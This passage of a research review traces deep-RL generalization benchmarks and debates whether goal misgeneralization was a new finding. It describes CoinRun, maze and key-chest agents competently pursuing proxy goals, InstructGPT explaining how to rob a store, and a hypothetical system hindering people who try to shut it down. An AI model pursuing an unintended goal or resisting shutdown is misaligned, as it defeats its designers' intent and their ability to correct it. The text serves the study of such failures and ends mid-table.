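# Zero-shot generalization research in deep reinforcement learning and the novelty of goal misgeneralization

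## How agents are tested on levels they were not trained on

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. AI safety researchers gave it that name. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) presented what they believed were the first empirical demonstrations in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, under the earlier name "objective robustness failure". They used modified versions of games from another research community, which had already spent several years studying agents in unfamiliar levels. It is disputed whether that community had already seen the same failure and called it something else.

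### Agents, policies and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a game that has all the parts of the test setup in simple form. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it observes, here the picture on the screen, into an action. The coin is the only source of reward; suppose it is worth 10 points. An episode is one attempt at a level, and it ends when the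 agent takes the coin, dies by hitting an obstacle, or runs out of its 1,000 time steps. The return is the total reward from an episode, so in CoinRun it is either 10 or 0.

During training, most algorithms also discount reward that arrives late, which gives the agent an incentive to collect it sooner. Cobbe and colleagues multiplied reward by 0.999 for every step of delay, so a coin counts for about 9.5 points if the agent reaches it after 50 steps and about 6.1 if it takes 500.

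The agent earns nothing for moving right. In every level of the ordinary game, though, moving right is the way to the coin.

### Why researchers tested agents where they had trained them

Until about 2018, researchers usually reported how well an agent scored in the same environment they had trained it in. This practice followed from the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function. The model describes one environment, and the classical problem is to do as well as possible there. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that this setup has no separate stages for training and testing.

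The Arcade Learning Environment, the leading test bed, offers dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. Its designers wanted a single learning algorithm that could master many of them without game-specific knowledge. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the original protocol divided the games into a training set and a test set. Researchers tuned the algorithm's settings on the training games, then let it learn the test games from scratch. This tested the generality of the algorithm, and nobody expected the policy it produced for one game to work on any other.

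The weakness of this arrangement was that an agent could score highly by memorizing a good sequence of button presses, because the Atari emulator started each game in the same state and the same actions always had the same results. A method called Brute did this without looking at the screen. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues report that in results from 2015 it beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues recommended a remedy called sticky actions, in which the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one, so a memorized sequence soon no longer matches the state of the game.

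Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues found that sticky actions and random starting positions did not reliably prevent agents from memorizing their training levels or reveal when they had. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 randomly generated mazes and tested them on others. Training reward reached the optimum in every case, but test reward varied widely, and agents trained on only ten mazes did badly on new ones. In a further experiment, the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward at random in the training mazes, so that in the extreme case there was nothing to learn that would carry over to a new maze. Agents with small training sets still came close to the maximum training reward, which they could have done only by memorizing.

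Several other groups reached similar conclusions within months. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) argued that a simulator with a fixed random seed is a finite, deterministic program, so with enough data "memorization is inevitable". *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) criticized the field for tending to "train on the test set".

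In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested agents on the alternative modes built into many Atari games. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road full of traffic. The researchers trained DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, for 50 million frames on the default mode, then tested the resulting policy on a mode with identical graphics in which vehicles can alternate between two speeds. It averaged 15.8 points, against 29.9 for an agent trained in that mode from the start. They observed that going up while avoiding cars would work in every mode, but that DQN did not seem to have learned this. They therefore commented on what the agent had learned as well as its score, but did not name a different goal that it was pursuing.

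### Contexts and zero-shot transfer

To test agents on new levels, researchers need a way to treat many levels as one problem. They usually cite Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021). *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* extends a 2015 model called the contextual Markov decision process, which is a family of related environments. Each level or version of the environment is fixed by a context, which is a seed or a set of parameters. In CoinRun, the context is the level's seed. For a simulated robot, it might be the values of friction and gravity.

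The context can affect the starting state, how actions change the state, the reward, and what the agent observes, but the available actions are the same throughout the family. The context changes only between episodes, and a probability distribution determines how often each context comes up. The agent may or may not be able to observe the context.

A researcher then chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. Zero-shot policy transfer is the problem of producing, from a limited amount of experience in the training contexts, a policy that earns the highest expected return in the test contexts. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no training in the test contexts and no data from them beforehand. The policy may still have a memory that lasts through an episode, so an agent can notice partway through that the floor is slippery and step more carefully from then on, but it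 may not improve its network over many test episodes. The benchmark that Nichol and colleagues built from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games therefore falls outside the definition, since it allowed a million time steps of training on each test level.

Kirk and colleagues defend the strict version because, they argue, current algorithms learn too slowly and too dangerously to do much of their learning in the real world, so a policy has to work reasonably well as soon as it is deployed. *Before We Adapt* (2026), a study of agents that learn a series of tasks, still describes most work on zero-shot generalization in terms of contexts, as their framework does.

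### The generalization gap

Write R(π, C) for the average return of a policy π over a set of contexts C. The generalization gap is then

Gap(π) = R(π, training contexts) − R(π, test contexts)

Suppose an agent trains on 500 CoinRun levels, where each coin is worth 10 points, and then collects the coin in 475 of them. Its average return on the training levels is 475 × 10 / 500 = 9.5. On 1,000 new levels it collects the coin 700 times, for an average return of 7.0. The gap between training and new levels is 9.5 − 7.0 = 2.5 points.

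Work before the survey used slightly different versions of its formula. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau compared the average over the training seeds with the average over 100 test seeds. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, compared the training average with the expected return over the whole distribution that the training environments were drawn from. The survey's formula can be applied to any two sets of contexts, including a test set that looks nothing like the training set.

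Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure of generalization, with the gap between training and test performance as a supplement. They have reservations about the gap because a policy that acts at random does equally badly in training and testing, so its gap is about zero. The size of the gap also means little if the rewards in training and testing are not comparable.

A different limitation, which test performance shares, matters more for the dispute over goal misgeneralization. Both measures are averages of reward, so they don't show what the agent in the example did in the 300 new levels where it failed to collect the coin. It may have fallen into a pit every time, or it may just as well have jumped neatly over the coin and carried on.

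### Same-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

In a same-distribution test, the new levels come from the distribution that produced the training levels. This is the usual test when an algorithm generates levels from seeds, with some seeds used for training and others for testing. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the Procgen suite of games, recommends training on 500 levels of each game and testing on held-out ones. Because the same algorithm generates both sets, the coin in CoinRun is at the far right in the test levels too.

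In an out-of-distribution test, the levels come from a different distribution than the training levels. Kirk and colleagues give an example in which some training levels vary friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and the others vary gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. A test with friction and gravity both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a way the agent has not seen. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 uses values outside the training range and is harder. They see no reason to expect an ordinary policy to handle entirely unseen values correctly without additional knowledge. Separating tests within the training distribution from tests outside it is still standard. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), for example, defines separate sets of contexts for training, for evaluation within the training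 distribution and for evaluation outside it.

Koch and colleagues tested agents out of distribution by moving the coin. Poor results outside the training distribution would have surprised nobody in the field by then, but the researchers presented the way the agents failed as new.

### One policy that is right everywhere

Irpan and Song proposed a criterion for judging whether a change such as moving the coin is fair. Under their principle of unchanged optimality, a benchmark for generalization should have a single policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, this can be taken for granted, since a darkened picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. In reinforcement learning, such a policy may not exist.

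The main example is a simulated robot whose gravity changes between environments. The robot observes only the positions and velocities of its joints, and a single observation does not reveal how strong gravity is. The best action depends on gravity, so no policy that uses only the current observation can be optimal under both low and high gravity. The agent fails because the benchmark leaves out information it needs. This can be fixed by adding the gravity value to the observation or by giving the policy a record of recent states and actions from which to infer it. When the reward changes between contexts, the agent likewise usually needs some indication of what the reward now is.

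"Go to the coin" meets the principle wherever the coin lies. The coin appears in the game's images, it pays the same reward as before, and Koch and colleagues made sure that the agent could reach it. Irpan and Song analyzed only same-distribution tests, so applying the principle here extends it a little. "Go right" works just as well in the training levels but fails once the coin moves. Irpan and Song noted in 2019 that even when the principle holds, a policy that gets the most reward in training need not be the best one overall. The principle guarantees that a right answer exists, but not that training will find it or that the training levels contain enough information to pick it out.

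### Failing with and without competence

An agent can fail in two ways when the coin is moved, both of which give a return of 0. In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays capable but pursues a target other than the intended one, for example by running smoothly past the coin to the end of the level. In a capability failure, the agent stops acting competently towards any target, for example by walking into the first obstacle.

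*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in two ways. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When its view was flipped upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When the expert was replaced with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles as skilfully as before but followed its partner and incurred repeated penalties. In this case the return distinguishes the two failures, because an agent that does nothing usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while the one that follows its partner scores far below zero.

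Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization a strict subset of generalization failures. They thereby concede part of the case for prior art, because this places it in the family of problems that benchmark researchers had been studying. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also distinguishes competent from incompetent failure, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines goal misgeneralization as competent pursuit of an unintended goal on out-of-distribution inputs.

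### Timeline, 2017 to 2022

The dates are those of first posting, except for the conference paper of July 2022.

| Date | Work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Machado and colleagues | Warn that agents can memorize deterministic Atari games; recommend sticky actions |
| April 2018 | Nichol and colleagues | Build a benchmark from *Sonic* games with separate training and test levels |
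| April 2018 | Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues | Show that agents with equal, optimal training reward can differ sharply on new mazes |
| June 2018 | Zhang, Ballas and Pineau | Measure the gap between training and test seeds |
| October 2018 | Farebrother and colleagues | Test Atari policies on slightly different modes of the same game |
| December 2018 | Cobbe and colleagues | Introduce CoinRun |
| June 2019 | Irpan and Song | State the principle of unchanged optimality |
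| December 2019 | *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* | Introduces Procgen |
| May 2021 | Koch and colleagues | Move the coin; report "objective robustness" failures |
| November 2021 | Kirk and colleagues | Survey the field and unify its terms |
| July 2022 | Langosco and colleagues, at the ICML conference | Publish the moved-coin work under the name goal misgeneralization |
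| October 2022 | Shah and colleagues | Extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning |

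## The case that goal misgeneralization was a new finding

The claim to novelty grew between the two versions of the moved-coin experiments. In 2021, Koch and colleagues claimed only to have given the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) added a formal definition. They also wrote that no earlier academic work had focused on this failure, and that earlier work had largely failed to separate it from capability failure.

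Koch and colleagues granted that people who work on deep reinforcement learning "may generally be aware that this type of failure is possible", and they credited the idea to earlier writers on AI safety. Their own claim was that they had deliberately produced goal misgeneralization in trained agents and shown that it was more than poor test performance.

### How it differs from failures already known

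Researchers already used the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for agents that skillfully do something unwanted because it earns a high score on a faulty reward function. But an agent that runs past the coin earns a low score on a correct reward function. Koch and colleagues emphasize this difference because it means that fixing the reward function does not remove the problem.

Koch and colleagues also had to distinguish goal misgeneralization from ordinary poor generalization. An image classifier whose training images show cows only in Alpine pastures will typically fail to recognize a cow on a beach, because it has learned to rely on the grass. The researchers accept that their agents fail for the same reason, having learned something that correlates with reward in training but not later. But they argue that because an agent, unlike a classifier, acts over many steps, the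 same mistake can make it either flounder or competently pursue the wrong goal.

They expect the failure only when some proxy roughly tracks the reward during training but diverges from it in the test. The training levels must also be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new levels, since otherwise it just memorizes moves. This need for varied levels would help explain why nobody had demonstrated the failure earlier, if indeed nobody had. Until benchmarks with thousands of generated levels arrived in 2018 and 2019, few agents had skills robust enough to pursue the wrong goal on new levels.

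Even together, these conditions don't guarantee the failure. The agent may still learn the intended target, depending on the biases of the learning algorithm. Koch and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy more often when the proxy is simpler than the true reward, easier to predict, or present at more moments of an episode. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced humans who want food, friendship and love. The taste for high-calorie food served our ancestors well but now often leads to obesity.

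### Where the distinction came from

The idea was published two years before the experiments. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, concerns the special case of a mesa-optimizer, their term for a trained model that itself searches for actions that serve some objective. Training favours models that earn high reward, but the model's objective only has to agree with the reward on the training data. On other data, they wrote, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not."

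Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, so during training "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors, the agent may reliably go to the blue door or just as reliably to the red objects. A footnote adds that it might also fail to generalize at all. Hubinger and colleagues did not run the experiment. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems, and thought that producing one in a system of the time would probably take an artificial setup.

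Mikulik (2019), one of the co-authors, soon restated the distinction without relying on the rest of that theory. *2-D Robustness*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposed treating robustness as two separate quantities, capability and alignment with the intended objective. In this view, more robustness is not always better. If a system has the wrong objective, people may prefer that it "get totally confused in new situations" rather than remain competent.

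Mikulik admitted that the proposal's two new axes lacked a clear measure like the generalization gap, which measures the usual notion of robustness. To provide one, a reader of *2-D Robustness* suggested inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new situation, then counting how much training a fresh system needs to do equally well on it. The 2022 definition also infers a reward function from behaviour, but uses it differently.

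Within a month of the post, members of the same community had proposed tests on the forum. Hubinger suggested training an agent in mazes where the target always sits in the same place, and Matthew Barnett suggested a game of keys and chests. Koch and colleagues built both. This is a strong point in favour of novelty, because the group was testing a prediction others had already published rather than naming a puzzling result after the fact.

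### Agents and devices

Saying that an agent "pursues" the end of the level requires an account of what pursuing means. In 2021 Koch and colleagues relied on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does, even if nothing in its network represents the goal. They left a rigorous version of this account for later work. Laurent Orseau, who had already written one, joined them for the 2022 paper.

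*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) divides descriptions of a system into two kinds. A device description gives a rule that turns inputs into outputs, while an agent description gives a function that the system is trying to maximize. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. The neural network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is, mechanically, an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

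Langosco and colleagues turn this into a test for goal misgeneralization. Write τ for a trajectory, the record of what a policy observed and did during an episode. Then take a set of possible reward functions R and a set of possible devices d, and give each member of each set a prior weight η. The two mixtures are

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η_agt(R) · p(τ | R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η_dev(d) · p(τ | d)

The agent mixture, p_agt, is the average probability of the trajectory if the policy is trying to maximize one of the reward functions. The device mixture, p_dev, is its average probability if the policy is following one of the fixed rules. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and, on average over its test trajectories, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). If it earns little reward and the device mixture fits better, the failure is one of capability. With equal prior odds on the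 two kinds of description, Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a probability that the policy is an agent:

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

The term p(τ | R) has to allow for mistakes, since no trained policy is perfect. Following Orseau and colleagues, the researchers assume that the policy takes a best action for R with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and they average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose a path has ten steps, and at each step exactly one of four moves brings the policy closer to a target square. If the policy makes the best move every time, the path's probability is the average of (1 − ε)^10, which is 1/11, or about 0.09. If it makes the best move only five times, the probability is about 0.0000015. If the square is the target, a single direct path to it is therefore far more probable than a single wandering path.

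### The gridworld check

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, using four types of generated paths. Two types were successes, with the goal left in its old place or moved. To imitate goal misgeneralization, they moved the intended goal to a random square and made each path run directly to the old goal. To imitate a capability failure, they started each path from a random square and moved at random for 50 steps. If such a path crossed the one route that the policy was supposed to have learned, from a fixed start to the goal, it followed that route from there on.

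Each candidate reward function gave a reward of 1 for reaching a particular square, and the set included the intended goal even when that goal moved from one path to the next. The candidate devices could react only to whether the square directly ahead was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. Given these candidates, the probability that the paths came from an agent was 0.9999 for those imitating goal misgeneralization and 0.0674 for those imitating a capability failure.

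The definition therefore sorts clear cases as its designers wanted. This is weaker evidence about trained networks, because the researchers scripted the paths, modelling them on what they had seen their maze agents do, and chose reward functions of just the form that those paths served. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the classification depends on such choices and call the probability subjective. An observer who starts with a richer set of devices, or with other prior weights, may classify the same behaviour differently. In CoinRun, for example, "jump at obstacles and otherwise press right" looks much like a device.

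### A definition based on what the model could have done

Shah and colleagues needed a definition that would apply outside reinforcement learning, so theirs does not use trajectories or mixtures. They define a model as capable of a task in some setting if a small amount of tuning, such as a better prompt or a little extra training, would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another.

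Shah and colleagues' definition adds the requirement that the model be capable of the intended goal. A CoinRun agent might run competently to the end of a level where the coin lies on a ledge it never learned to reach. Langosco and colleagues' definition could count this as goal misgeneralization, because the reward is low and the behaviour looks directed, but Shah and colleagues' would not, because the agent could not have taken the coin even if it had been trying to. The stricter definition fits the claim that the agent's skills generalized and only its goal did not. It is also harder to apply, because someone has to find out what the model could do after a little tuning.

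Their example from outside games uses Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind. The researchers prompted it with worked examples in which a user asks for the value of an arithmetic expression with two unknowns, and the assistant asks for the unknown values before working out the answer. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns well. When an expression had none, such as 6 + 2, it still asked an unnecessary question first, for instance what the value of 6 was, though it could plainly do the sum. Its behaviour fitted the goal "ask at least one question, then answer", which matches the intended goal in every worked example.

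### Moving the coin

For the main experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on new levels where the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent dodged enemies and cleared obstacles as before. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and went on to the end of the level.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" counted two kinds of failure in the test levels. An agent that died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level counted as a capability failure, and one that missed the coin and reached the end counted as a failure of the objective. Counting them separately is a modest change, but the average return doesn't distinguish them, and the distinction is a large part of what the experiment added to earlier tests on new levels.

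Langosco and colleagues also showed how the same game can produce a plain capability failure. They changed the contrast of the image the agent received and left the coin where it was.

To check whether the result was a quirk of one training run, the researchers took a CoinRun agent that another group had trained and published for a different purpose, and tested it in the modified levels. It also ran to the end unless it happened to hit the coin.

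The failure was easy to reduce. The researchers trained other agents with the coin placed at random in 1% to 10% of the training levels. Judging from their graph, random placement in 2% of levels cut the rate of objective failures to roughly a third, and higher shares reduced it further, though capability failures became somewhat more common. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin at random positions within the last fifth of the level, and it learned to collect the coin wherever it lay. The designers knew which feature to vary, however. Someone who does not know which proxy the agent has picked up would have to guess, so the failure may be more serious in practice than the small amount of variation needed would suggest.

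The claim that the agent ignored the coin also needs some qualification. A policy that could not see the coin would still hit it fairly often, because the route to the right passes through many of the places where a coin may be. Langosco and colleagues used such a policy as a baseline. Even their worst agent, trained with the coin always at the end, missed the coin less often than that policy would, so the coin seems to have influenced its behavior somewhat. This is in tension with Shah and colleagues' replication, where making the coin invisible left the reward nearly unchanged. In both studies the agents mostly ran to the end, but if Langosco and colleagues' baseline is right, "go right, and take the coin if it is convenient" describes their agent better than "go right".

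### Cheese in the corner

The maze experiment carries out Hubinger's suggestion. The agent has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. In the ordinary Procgen game the cheese can be anywhere, but Koch and colleagues always put it in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent found its way through unfamiliar mazes to the top right corner and ignored the cheese.

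The maze experiment is in some ways a cleaner demonstration than CoinRun, because reaching a corner of a maze takes navigation and is harder to dismiss as a habit of pressing one button. But the researchers grouped the two experiments together, suggesting that in both the agent had replaced a visual target with a position because a position is simpler to act on.

### A choice between colour and shape

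In another version of the maze in the 2022 paper, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so position could not serve as a proxy. In the test mazes, which had no yellow line, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it usually followed colour rather than shape. In the 2021 version, the agent was trained to reach a yellow gem and tested with a yellow star and a red gem. It again chose yellow, except when it got stuck in a corner.

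It is hard to call this a failure, because nothing in training indicated whether the agent should pursue colour or shape, and its choice would be wrong only if the designer had wanted lines. The experiment does show that the agent chose very consistently even though training had left the choice open. The preference for colour may not be general, since *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* reports that shape mattered more than colour for its own maze agents.

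### Keys and chests

In the coin and cheese experiments, the proxy matched the reward perfectly throughout training. Barnett's game does not need a perfect match. The agent moves through a maze of keys and chests and is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent did well by taking every key it could find. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

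The agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Because training discounts late reward, the detour lowered its return. Occasionally the agent did even worse, spending the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys that the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Koch and colleagues described its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

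Keys are an instrumental goal, worth having only because they open chests. This experiment probably comes closest to the failures that safety researchers worry about, since almost any complex task has intermediate steps that an agent could come to value for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a related mistake in the reward function. In its main example, attaching even a small reward to an instrumental goal can make it optimal for a policy to stay there and never go on to the real goal. That would be a fault in the designer's specification, whereas the reward function for keys and chests was correct.

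### The wall that the agent could walk through

The CoinRun agent's learning algorithm trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic helps train the actor but does not choose actions, so the two can disagree. The 2022 paper examined whether they had learned the same thing.

In CoinRun, a wall marks the end of each level. When Langosco and colleagues traced which parts of the image most affected the critic's estimate, the end wall stood out, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws mattered only occasionally. The critic seemed to treat reaching the wall as the valuable event. To test whether the actor also had the goal of reaching the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. An actor with that goal should have stopped there, but in all 114 trials the actor went through and kept moving right.

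The actor's behaviour fits "move right" better than "reach the end of the level", the description Koch and colleagues had given a year earlier. Both descriptions fit the agent's behaviour on every ordinary level, whether or not the coin has been moved, and only a further change to the game separated them. Another change could separate "move right" from some other description that has fitted equally well so far. If the actor and the critic favour different things, it is also unclear whose preference should count as the agent's goal. The definition settles this by considering only behaviour, which excludes the critic's estimates.

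### Examples that nobody set out to make

Langosco and colleagues designed their test levels to bring out the failure, but two of the examples that Shah and colleagues collected occurred without anyone trying to produce them. One is the agent that followed its partner to the coloured spheres in the wrong order. Shah and colleagues add that it did far worse than an agent acting at random. It also received its rewards in its observations, so in principle it had the information to detect that something was wrong.

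The other is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which would explain in detail how to rob a grocery store. This case is doubtful because the people who rated its answers during training were told to put helpfulness ahead of the other two aims, so they may have given such answers high scores. If they did, the reward was misspecified and this is a case of specification gaming. Settling the matter would require knowing how the raters would have scored a polite refusal.

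Shah and colleagues also built two small gridworlds. In one, apples are worth a point and monsters take a point away, but a shield destroys a monster on contact. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and another on episodes of 100, and tested both for 200 steps. Both collected shields while there were monsters. Once the monsters were gone, the agent trained on 100-step episodes switched almost entirely to apples, while the agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting many shields it no longer needed. The difference in training episode length was enough to make one agent treat shields as something like an end rather than a means.

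The other gridworld has no division between training and testing. An agent learns continually while it earns reward by chopping down trees. It learned to chop as fast as it could and wiped out the trees, although the best policy was to harvest them slowly enough for them to grow back. The trees eventually returned and the agent learned to do better, which it could not have done if the trees had been unable to grow back. This example matters for the definition because it suggests that the failure doesn't depend on a separate test stage. A change in the agent's own abilities can be enough to make an old proxy harmful.

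Later reinforcement learning research has adopted the distinction. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) builds a formal theory of proxy goals on it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a different framework but accepts the distinction as a sensible way to describe behaviour. This suggests that the concept is useful, though it may still be a new name for an old observation.

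### Why competent failure might be more dangerous

The people who named the failure had a practical reason to distinguish it from a lack of capability. Koch and colleagues argued that an incapable agent can cause only accidents, such as a self-driving car failing to brake. An agent that capably pursues the wrong objective can use its skills to reach states that are "potentially arbitrarily bad", and it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Mikulik had given the example of a system capable enough to hinder people who try to shut it down. Langosco and colleagues summarize the threat as a failure aimed at achieving something rather than a random one.

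The agent among the coloured spheres shows the effect on a small scale, since following the wrong partner left it far worse off than standing still would have. The effect is absent in CoinRun, where running past the coin does no more harm than falling into a pit.

The 2022 paper cites a mathematical result for its claim about arbitrarily bad states. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, increasing one attribute means reducing another. If the robot keeps doing better on its objective until the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because as long as any of it remains, the robot can trade it for a little more of something in the objective.

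In one of their illustrations, the owner of a content recommendation system cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system optimizes only two of the four. Whichever two the owner picks, overall utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls below where it started. A second theorem gives the general conditions under which a person can end up worse off without limit. One of these conditions is that the attributes left out of the objective can fall far enough.

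The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The robot must optimize indefinitely and get as close as possible to the best achievable value of its objective, and the person must not correct the objective along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular corrections can make the outcome good again. The designer also gave their robot its incomplete objective directly. Applying the result to goal misgeneralization therefore means assuming that an objective acquired in training behaves like one written by a designer, and that the agent will pursue it just as thoroughly in new situations. The Procgen agents do not optimize this thoroughly, since they only reach a wall or a corner before the episode ends.

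It also isn't clear that an incompetent system can do only limited damage. A controller that starts acting incoherently while running a chemical plant could kill many people without pursuing any goal. A competent system is more persistent because it can get around obstacles, including people who try to correct it, which a confused system usually can't do. How much worse this makes the failure depends on how far the wrong goal conflicts with what people want, how much the system can affect, and how soon someone notices.

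A reader of *2-D Robustness* gave another reason to treat the two failures differently, one that doesn't depend on either being catastrophic. Capability failures may go away as systems become larger and better trained, while alignment failures may get worse. If so, a benchmark that records only total reward could show steady improvement even as the remaining failures shift from confusion towards competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

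## The case that the idea already existed

A sceptic can accept every result of the moved-coin experiments and still deny that they revealed a new kind of failure. Machine learning researchers already knew that a model may learn a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in training, and then fail when the two no longer occur together. On this view, the agent that runs past the coin is another example of that failure. This argument is a reconstruction from the research papers, not the published position of a named critic.

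Two of the ideas behind goal misgeneralization, shortcut learning (Geirhos et al., 2020) and underspecification (D'Amour et al., 2020), were in print before Koch and colleagues posted their experiments in May 2021. Two others came later that year. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, July) treated unseen levels as a form of hidden uncertainty, and Kirk and colleagues (November) described tests that separate factors linked in training. These later papers are parallel work, so they can show that reinforcement learning researchers were thinking along similar lines, but not that they had the idea first.

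### Shortcuts

In shortcut learning, a neural network bases its predictions on a feature that is easy to use and works on the training data but is unreliable elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues cite Geirhos and co-authors when describing this general weakness of deep learning, and again when explaining that agents learn proxies because a proxy may depend on simpler features than the intended objective.

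In CoinRun, the shortcut is to move right. To pursue the coin, the agent has to find a small object on the screen and work out where it lies relative to itself. Moving right requires neither step and reaches the coin just as reliably in the training levels.

Most of the well-known older cases come from image classification, and Shah and colleagues list several in an appendix as examples of goal misgeneralization. Two of these findings date from 2018. In one, a classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. In the other, a system was more likely to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from hospitals whose patients were in worse health. Shah and colleagues suggest that these systems' goals were, in effect, to detect rulers and to identify the hospital.

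The appendix also describes an experiment designed much like the CoinRun experiment in which the coin was moved. In 2016, Ribeiro and co-authors trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using only wolf pictures with snow in them. The classifier answered "wolf" when there was snow and "husky" when there was none, whatever else the picture showed. In both experiments, the researchers tied the intended feature to another one during training and then checked which one the model had learned. If this counts as goal misgeneralization, Ribeiro and co-authors deliberately demonstrated it five years before the CoinRun experiment.

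It is less clear that a classifier's reliance on a spurious correlation should count as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues credit all of these classifiers with the same capability, detecting features in images, which nearly every working classifier has. Requiring capabilities to survive therefore excludes very little, and almost any spurious correlation would qualify. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious because they find it difficult to separate a failure of capability from a failure of goal in supervised learning. They think the two can be told apart in reinforcement learning, where capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works and the goal to understanding what earns reward.

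The two papers that established the term disagree about how broadly it applies. Shah and colleagues define it more broadly, so more of what it covers was already known.

### Underspecification

Underspecification helps explain why a network can settle on a shortcut during training. Langosco and colleagues summarize D'Amour and co-authors as saying that a deep network can learn many patterns that explain the training data equally well, so practitioners may have to provide more information to single out the one they want.

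Shah and colleagues give an example simple enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights from two choices a customer, Alice, made. It scores each flight by weighting its cost, number of stops and whether it flies at night, and looks for weights that make Alice's choices score highest.

| | Flight Alice chose | Flights she turned down |
|---|---|---|
| First booking | Non-stop, night, cost 7 | One stop, night, cost 4; one stop, day, cost 8 |
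| Second booking | Non-stop, night, cost 8 | One stop, night, cost 5; one stop, day, cost 7 |

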